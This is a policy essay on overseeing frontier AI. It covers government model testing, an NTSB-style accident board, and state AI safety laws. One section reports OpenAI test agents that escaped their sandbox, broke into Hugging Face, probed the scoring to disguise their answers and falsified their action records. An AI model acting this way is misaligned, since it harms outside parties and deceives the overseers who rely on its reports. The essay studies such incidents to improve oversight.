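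Even this limited check would depend on how many models CAISI could test at once. Suppose CAISI can test two models at a time, each test takes three weeks, and the law allows 30 days. If three developers submit models on the same day, CAISI cannot start on the third until day 22 and would finish on day 42. Under OpenAI's rule, the third developer could release its model 12 days before the results were ready, whereas a rule like today's drug law would make it wait. The check would therefore fail when several powerful new models arrived together, which competition between the labs makes more likely.

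The Institute for Security and Technology suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension like the one in the 1938 drug law.

More money would solve only part of the problem. Running tests takes much less computation than training a model, so the main costs, according to the markup, would probably be expert staff and secure facilities for classified work. Most of these experts work at the companies that CAISI would evaluate. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and temporary tours of duty in government, but no rules on recusal or on how soon an evaluator could return to a developer. Faster hiring also would not narrow the gap between government and company pay.

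There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), two of the dangers that matter most to OpenAI's plan. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with developers, partly from measurements the developers supply. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime. It accepts that CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but wants the methods published and independently checked, with CAISI as their final author.

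OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. Its blueprint would make evaluations compulsory only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, though it includes no test for when that has happened. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws before building up CAISI, there could be years with neither working state rules nor a working federal check.

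The blueprint's ban on federal agencies using unevaluated models may have more force. The government controls its own purchasing, so it can impose the ban without new power over developers. If the ban also covered models released after a missed deadline, developers that wanted federal customers would have a reason to wait for the evaluation. OpenAI's promise of release "without penalty" leaves it unclear whether the ban would apply to those models.

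### Expertise without the power to compel

The closest precedent for the institutes is the research office that Congress gave the NRC in 1974. Like that office, CAISI and the UK institute give officials their own source of safety evidence. Both institutes began before any AI catastrophe.

Reforms that followed disasters usually gave officials the power to compel companies to comply, as the 1938 drug law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did. The government institutes that test AI models have no such power over AI developers.

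The Elixir Sulfanilamide case shows why expertise alone may not be enough. In 1937 the FDA had chemists who could analyze the medicine and inspectors who could track down the bottles, but it had no power to remove a drug just because it was poisonous. It could seize this one only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the manufacturer had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal ground to act.

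Officials improvised similarly in June 2026, when they used export controls to take Fable offline. Bullock points out that export controls were not designed for frontier AI and that using them here may have been legally questionable. A statute that let the government act on a test result would be safer for the public and fairer to the company. But it would not guarantee action, as the failure of Japan's nuclear inspectors before Fukushima showed.

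### The case for starting with voluntary access

Defenders of the institutes can reply that companies gave them access voluntarily sooner than a law could have required it. Congress was discussing a licensing agency in May 2023 and has still not created one. Meanwhile, the UK institute recruited specialists for less than the private sector pays, built testing tools that nonprofits around the world use, and helped inspire similar bodies in ten other countries. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot punish them. Developers already give CAISI models with the safeguards removed, but their lawyers might resist doing so for an agency that could use the results to block a release.

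This is a good argument for having started with agreements, and it is stronger for Britain than for the United States. Most leading developers are American, and they could delay a British launch at modest cost, so Reynolds has reason to worry about losing access. They could not easily abandon their American offices, datacenters and customers, so Congress could demand access with much less risk of refusal.

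The June export controls also weakened the promise of testing without punishment in the United States, giving American developers some reason to be guarded with government testers. No statute governs how officials may use what they learn from testing. A law could require developers to give testers access while limiting how the government may use the results.

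## Independent accident investigation

Auditors and government testers look for dangers before an accident happens. After an accident, someone has to work out what went wrong. A regulator is badly placed to do this because its own decisions may have contributed to the accident.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) handling of the DC-10 airliner shows the problem with a regulator investigating accidents itself. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew only just managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recommended that the FAA order changes to the door. The head of the FAA instead let the manufacturer arrange the changes voluntarily. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The manufacturer had recorded the changes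 as made on this aircraft, but a key one was missing. If the FAA had run the inquiry, it would have had to judge its own decision not to order the changes.

In 1974 the NTSB and the FAA were both part of the Transportation Department. At the end of that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which took the board out of the department the following April. Congress reasoned that an investigator may have to criticize any of the agencies that regulate transport, so it should not be part of one. The board doesn't write safety rules for airlines, so it has no rules of its own to defend. Its independence from the president is less secure, as President Trump showed when he fired its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

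### How the NTSB investigates an air accident

1. The operator notifies the board immediately. Some dangerous events, such as a failure of the flight controls, count even if they hurt nobody.
2. The operator preserves the wreckage and records until investigators take custody. Before then, people may move wreckage only to help the injured, protect the public or prevent further damage to it.
3. The board names "parties," usually the airline, the manufacturers and the unions, which supply technical staff. The FAA takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party.
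4. Investigators run tests and interview witnesses. They can subpoena anything they do not get voluntarily.
5. The board publishes a preliminary report after about a month, and later opens a public file of the factual evidence.
6. A year or two after the accident, the members vote on its probable cause, usually at a public meeting.
7. The board issues recommendations. The Transportation Department has 90 days to answer those addressed to it, and can refuse them if it gives reasons.
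8. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts generally admit the investigators' factual findings.

The party system is a compromise, because Boeing's engineers know a Boeing aircraft better than anyone at the NTSB does, but Boeing may also face lawsuits over the crash. In a 1999 study, RAND warned that this conflict of interest could undermine the most complex investigations and urged the board to use more outside experts. Keeping the board's report out of court reduces the pressure somewhat, because a finding of probable cause cannot by itself decide a lawsuit.

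The board's main weakness is that it cannot make anyone follow its advice. Before the ValuJet crash, the FAA rejected the board's recommendation to install smoke detectors in cargo holds. In July 2026, the board's chair was still asking Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

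### Investigators outside transport

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, modeling it on the NTSB, after Bhopal and several American accidents, including a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas that killed 23 people. The board did not open until January 1998 because it had no money. It can subpoena evidence but cannot fine anyone or write plant safety rules. In its report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, the board faulted both BP and the federal workplace-safety regulator, which had inspected refineries too little. The 1990 law also required the board to write a rule making companies report accidents, but it did so only in 2020, after losing a lawsuit. The Trump administration has proposed closing the board.

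Governments without a standing investigator often appoint a commission, which can be fast and blunt. Congress gave the Kemeny commission subpoena power, and it reported on Three Mile Island in about six months. In 1986 the Rogers commission took four months to report on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts. Early on, it asked NASA to keep people involved in the launch decision out of the investigation. It found that engineers at the booster rocket manufacturer had opposed launching in the cold, and that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known this.

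Commissions also disband when they finish. Japan's parliamentary commission on Fukushima could demand documents, and it interviewed more than 1,100 people. When its members wanted to inspect equipment in one of the reactor buildings, the plant's owner, TEPCO, told them the building was too dark, and they gave up the visit. Journalists learned in 2013 that lighting had been available, but by then the commission no longer existed and could not go back.

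Aviation also has a way to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92, after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It shares them only after removing names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

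The closest precedent for CAISI, which tests AI models but has no power to demand them, comes from NIST, the standards institute that houses it. After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, engineers investigating the cause waited months for the building plans and could not stop the city from selling the steel for scrap. In 2002 Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act, which lets NIST send a team to a deadly building failure, enter the site, take evidence and issue subpoenas. NIST's findings do not bind those who write building codes, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in damages suits. It has used the law a handful of times, most recently after a condominium tower collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, killing 98 people.

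### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which can take long series of actions by themselves, and tried to isolate their environment from the internet. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for another way to pass found they could leave one another messages in a shared internal service, and from July 8 they exploited flaws in that service to get online. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories and saw some internal data there.

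Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On July 16 it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI, and on July 20 staff connected that activity to the attack, which had ended a week earlier. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

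There had been earlier warnings:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5:** responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline and fixed some weaknesses.
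- **July 7:** the hacking tests resumed. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

As with the United crew in 1974, somebody had seen the danger about six weeks before the serious event, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* slightly overstates the case when it argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents hit another company. OpenAI had published a post earlier that week about the same unreleased model escaping other tests, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) point out in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. But Congress, which can subpoena a company's records, had little reason to ask about a June alert it had never heard of.

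### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. Its report describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company keep such work confidential. OpenAI also invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, then published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

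The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly with AI help. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The findings corrected OpenAI's first account. OpenAI (2026) had written on July 21 that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. Some also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

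That correction is good evidence that outside investigators are worth having, even on restrictive terms. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and agreed to seven questions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how the agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. They therefore could not examine why staff let the test continue on June 27, a question an accident board would probably have spent much of its time on. OpenAI admits in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

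| | What happened | Under rules like the NTSB's |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | OpenAI informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 | Immediate notice to the board, perhaps as early as June 27 |
| Evidence | OpenAI saved some records while rebuilding its systems | OpenAI would hold the evidence for the board, apart from urgent containment |
| Investigators | OpenAI chose them | Board staff, with OpenAI and Hugging Face as parties |
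| Access | Data OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine researchers | Subpoenas for records and testimony |
| Scope | Dates and questions agreed with OpenAI | The board's decision |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board's decision, within trade-secret law |
| Cause | Two separate reports, with OpenAI judging its own safeguards | A vote by the board |
| Remedies | OpenAI's own plan | Public recommendations and replies |

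Securing evidence would be harder than in aviation. Wreckage stays where it is, but OpenAI had to shut down agents that were still active, and some of its repairs required wiping machines. A rule on preserving evidence after AI incidents would need an exception for containment, with a duty to copy everything possible first. The investigators could not completely rule out that agents had altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it a day after agents gained control of related systems. They also could not run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and cut off access even for its own researchers.

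OpenAI let METR return twice, gave it more data each time and let it publish unflattering findings. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report flags. But METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need an invitation to investigate a crash. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence."

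A board would need its own equipment as well as its own powers. The METR group used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. At least one of the model's summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively.

### What Congress asked for

Congress had the power to compel answers but began with letters. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a July 31 letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Twenty-nine House Democrats sent Altman 23 questions on August 10, asked him to publish the logs, and gave him two weeks to respond (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

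OpenAI published a 37-page report two days after that deadline. It answered many of the questions about timing. But it left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, which the lawmakers had requested (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR received the raw transcripts but could print only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

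The Senate followed in September. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that Hawley opened an investigation with 16 questions, and that Blumenthal separately asked about the restrictions on the outside investigators. METR's president testified on September 30. Hearings can embarrass a company into answering, but few congressional staff could analyze a thousand long transcripts, and a committee may lose interest before the investigation ends.

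### Reporting duties without an investigator

The main AI laws and bills require developers to report incidents or give the regulator powers, but they do not set up a separate investigator. State laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York. California's definition counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, so the July incident might not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act is broader. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of its four triggers, including loss of control of a model, require no harm.

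Even a broad duty to report works only if the developer knows that something has happened. Such a duty would not have helped from July 8 to July 18, when OpenAI had not noticed the attack. After a report, FRONTIER would leave the follow-up largely to Commerce and the licensed auditors, and the auditors might already have approved the safeguards that failed. SAFE AI's resident evaluators could be in the same position. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents and examine general-purpose models, but that office is also the regulator.

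The White House began building its own reporting channel in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Because his department also buys AI, it is poorly suited to house an impartial investigator. The next day, federal agencies published guidance on handling incidents, but it is voluntary.

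Some proposals focus on collecting reports. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, and CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports. These could help developers learn from one another's near misses, especially if the body receiving the reports could not punish the developers who filed them. OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) suggested that an existing public database of AI incidents might already fill this role. That database relies on public information, so it would have included Hugging Face's announcement but not OpenAI's internal alerts.

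### Proposals for an AI accident board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB. In their September article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarizes, they argue that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI. Their board could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. States may not wait for Congress. The Aspen Institute has published a framework for them to investigate AI incidents, according to Fox-Sowell, in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

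The US government has already tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which opened in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, brought together officials and experts from private companies. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it still published a harsh report on Microsoft, concluding that the company could have prevented Chinese hackers from getting into senior officials' email. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were studying Chinese attacks on American phone companies. It didn't need approval from Congress because an executive order had created the board.

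In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed a board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Creating the board by statute would make it harder to abolish. To investigate incidents as the NTSB does, it would also need subpoena power and full-time investigators. It would need a budget from the start, as the Chemical Safety Board's first seven years show.

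Companies can fairly object that an investigation might expose trade secrets or teach criminals how to repeat an attack. The NTSB faces a similar problem with cockpit voice recordings, and federal law stops it from releasing the audio. Arnold and Llerena would likewise protect some confidential material. The METR report suggests this is workable, since most of its findings were published despite OpenAI's redactions. The bigger risk may be that a company's lawyers would make it less helpful once the investigator could compel it to cooperate. Keeping the board's conclusions out of damages suits would reduce that risk, but it would deny injured people some useful evidence.

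A second objection is that AI has too few accidents to keep a board busy. The NTSB looks into more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, which gives its investigators constant practice. But an AI board that also examined near misses would have plenty of work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases at four large developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A thorough inquiry into one case could take months, because METR wants investigators to rerun the models and search the training data for the origin of the behavior.

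NIST's building teams are a cheaper option because their members can do other work between disasters. Congress could give a similar team at NIST the power to investigate AI incidents. CAISI's testers have the right skills, but they might have examined the model that failed, so someone else should lead the investigation. The team would also answer to the Commerce Secretary, who under FRONTIER or SAFE AI would decide whether to block a model. That would repeat the arrangement Congress ended in 1974, when it separated the NTSB from the department that includes the FAA.

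The objection that investigations would overlap is the easiest to answer. After the July incident, OpenAI faced questions from both houses of Congress, and several state attorneys general showed interest. Arnold and Llerena would give one agency priority, as federal law does for the NTSB in most air accidents. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead instead. With AI, accidents would be harder to distinguish from crimes. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement as an attack by an unknown intruder, days before anyone knew it had begun as an accident in OpenAI's test.

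## How disasters were used in the state-law debates

State legislators began writing frontier AI laws more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. There had been no AI accident of that size, so supporters of the first major bill cited Chernobyl and Boeing. By the time California enacted a law in 2025, the main precedent cited for it was the tobacco industry hiding its own research. The duties on developers shrank over the same period.

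### SB 1047 and its regulator

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed that spring would have created the Frontier Model Division, a state body to oversee the most powerful models. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1.

In June an Assembly committee strengthened the bill by putting the division under a five-member board, with one seat each for academia, the AI industry and open-source developers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The division would accredit auditors, review developers' annual certifications and charge fees to cover its costs. From 2027 it could change the amount of computation that brought a model under the law. Developers would probably have held only one or two of the five seats, so the board would have come closer to independent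 oversight than anything California has since enacted.

Under the June text, a developer would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training a model, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled;
- test before release whether the model could cause mass casualties or a cyberattack costing $500 million;
- keep the model off the market if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained;
- obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028;
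- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

From 2028, nobody could have released a covered model without an outside auditor's signature, though the committee insisted, accurately, that this was not a state licensing regime.

Anthropic asked for the division's removal in July, and Wiener gave it up in August. His side argued that the Attorney General had always been the real enforcer, so a separate regulator added little. The amendments kept the board but enlarged it from five members to nine, and moved some of the division's work to an existing agency. They also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

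### Acting before a catastrophe

Ari Kagan, whose company Momentum cosponsored the bill, told lawmakers in July 2024 that they needed it to prevent an AI disaster like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*. Three Mile Island is an awkward precedent for creating an oversight body, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed when the accident happened.

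The best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two computer scientists whose research underlies modern AI. They wrote to state leaders in August 2024 with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, the four argued that deliberate effort by industry and government had made airplanes and drugs safe, and that letting Boeing regulate itself had produced "horrific" results.

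But the same letter reassured critics that SB 1047 "relies on company self-assessments of risk." *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an op-ed that Wiener's office helped arrange, was inconsistent in the same way. It praised the bill for relying on self-assessment but said in the next paragraph that companies must not grade their own homework. The bill did add audits and legal penalties, but its supporters were still using Boeing to justify a bill that they defended as leaving most of the judgment to the developer.

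Bengio's better argument, which did not depend on an earlier disaster, was that the law has to be in place before a model is openly released, because nobody can take back a released model. His example was a model that people were using to make child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, although the developer's terms forbade it. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, including himself, would have predicted how far AI would progress. If even the field's founders underestimated AI's progress, legislators who wait for clear evidence may not get much warning.

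Wiener tried to move away from talk of extinction. In August Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that his bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She also objected that the bill relied on testing standards that did not yet exist.

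Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that he was concerned with new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, which the developers themselves listed as risks. He pointed to a draft federal standard and argued that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act. He rejected licensing as too invasive, though he noted that Sam Altman had recommended it. He also argued that, historically, voluntary promises by industry had rarely served society well, "including in the technology sector."

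Other opponents shared Lofgren's doubts. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley called the danger of rogue AI "significantly overstated" in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed," KQED reported. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* accused Wiener of writing the precautionary principle into law by making developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

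The opponents were right that the harms had not happened. No model covered by the bill existed in June 2024 either, because the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computation needed to qualify. But the same objection could be made to any safety law passed before the first disaster, so it doesn't help in judging whether a particular law is a wise precaution.

Their criticisms of the drafting were more useful. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers could claim an exemption for harmless models only before training them, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, which left all covered developers subject to the bill's duties.

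### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Unlike those who called the danger speculative, however, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He also accepted that California might have to act alone.

He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he said could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. It also applied strict rules to a large model doing basic tasks, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He said any law should be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

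Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Bengio had written his op-ed partly to answer her.

### What the California Report took from history

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June, took no position on any bill. It answered the complaint about hypothetical harms by pointing out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Evidence for a law could therefore include modeling and history as well as observed harm. The report drew its main lessons from three histories.

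**Internet security** was the only one of the three that centered on an accident. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program he meant only to count the machines on the internet, but it copied itself out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The insecure design stayed in place as the internet became commercial. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should act while a technology's basic design can still change, much as SB 1047's supporters had argued. Their cost estimate is careless, putting the damage at "millions of dollars annually" and then citing consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

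Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful, but from the 1950s they publicly stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. Federal regulation began in 1966 with a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking might be hazardous. The companies fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies had known, and in 1998 they agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

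Energy companies behaved similarly over climate change. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon's scientists later projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues think independent risk assessment could have led to better decisions.

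They drew two of their main recommendations from the histories of tobacco and energy: developers should disclose their safety practices and test results, and outsiders should be able to check them. Their case for incident reporting relied less on these histories. They argued that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every harm, so governments need to hear about the failures.

They cautioned that AI companies might not share the motives of oil and tobacco companies. The comparison is also weak because much of their evidence that AI was becoming dangerous came from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their own models, whereas the tobacco companies were not open about the dangers of their products. The tobacco case also gives little support for relying on disclosure alone. The Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer two years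 before the first warning label, so ignorance does not explain why the label was so mild.

### SB 53 and the first dispute over compliance

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the California Report. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also protects some employees who report dangers. It does not define a safe model or prohibit a developer from releasing a dangerous one. Wiener described one difference from SB 1047 as "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

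The committee analysis of September 2025 explicitly connects the reports on new models to the tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about lung cancer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also lists what Wiener had cut since July "to address opposition concerns":

- The bill lost its independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
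- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covered, and a state department would advise the legislature instead.
- Some kinds of incident would count only if they caused actual harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally. They would send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential.

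The last cut is hard to reconcile with the tobacco precedent, because the tobacco companies hid their internal research. The state, though not the public, would at least see a summary, which is more than any government got from the tobacco companies in the 1950s.

Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other developers already did. The company contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener made further changes. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and pointed out that a small company could also build a dangerous model. Newsom signed the bill that month, saying it balanced public protection with the growth of the industry.

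The first public dispute over compliance came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehavior by models with that rating. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

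OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

SB 53 gave the Midas Project's complaint legal force, because a company can now be fined for breaking its published framework. But OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and chosen the tests that showed it had complied. An auditor might have settled the disagreement before release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

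### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done, and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it to resemble California's law. The changes removed the ban on deployment and lowered the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul said the law built on California's and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. The law also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. California has no such office.

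New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Both periods start when an incident is discovered, which in the Hugging Face case was July 20, 2026. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, before a 72-hour limit would have expired on July 23 or a 15-day limit on August 4. New York's deadline matters more for a developer that would rather delay reporting. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a company may not know all the facts even after 15 days. A short first report with later corrections would solve most of that problem, and California's law already allows developers to amend their reports.

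| Text | State body in charge | Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Outside audits | Incident deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | New division and board | Yes | Certificate before release from 2028 | 72 hours | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor; 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | New board; Attorney General enforces | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of computing cost; 30% for repeat violations |
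| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | No | From 2030 | 15 days | $10 million |
| SB 53, as signed | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General enforces | No | No | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
| RAISE, as passed | Attorney General | Yes | No | 72 hours | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |
| RAISE, after the rewrite | New office in the financial regulator | No | No | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

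Illinois brought back the audits with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. SB 1047's certificates would have begun the same year, although an annual audit does not delay a release. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its session in May, so it probably passed the bill before the Hugging Face attack.

Legislators from all three states can now cite incidents involving AI itself. In a letter released by his office, Senator Scott Wiener joined RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores and others in calling the behavior of recent models "a warning shot to us all." They asked developers to negotiate limits on their pace of development, with outside verification, while governments catch up.

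### Why transparency passed and stronger duties did not

The shift from citing accidents to citing concealment probably helped SB 53. For Chernobyl to persuade a legislator to vote for a strict law, the legislator has to believe that AI could cause something comparable. The tobacco precedent depends only on the belief that companies sometimes hide bad news, which is much easier to accept. Remedying concealment also demands little of developers, since they can publish their test results without changing their models.

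The texts give several reasons to doubt that this explains the weaker duties. SB 1047's supporters used the accident precedents and won in the legislature. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 while it still provided for its own regulator, and both houses passed the final version. The bill failed only because Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Bommasani and colleagues used the concealment cases to argue for more than disclosure. Citing tobacco, they wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and wanted independent verification. Wiener cut the audits from SB 53 less than three months after their report came out. Their examples of successful regulation were seat belts, building codes and pesticides, all of which governments regulate with binding rules about the product. A legislator who followed the whole report could easily have ended up with a tougher law than SB 53.

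The evidence for industry lobbying is more direct. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an "intense lobbying campaign" against SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and investment. The Assembly committee said that opponents' concerns led to the cuts to SB 53. In New York, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz announced a campaign against Bores in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the weaker RAISE Act. But Newsom signed SB 53 over the Chamber of Commerce's remaining objections.

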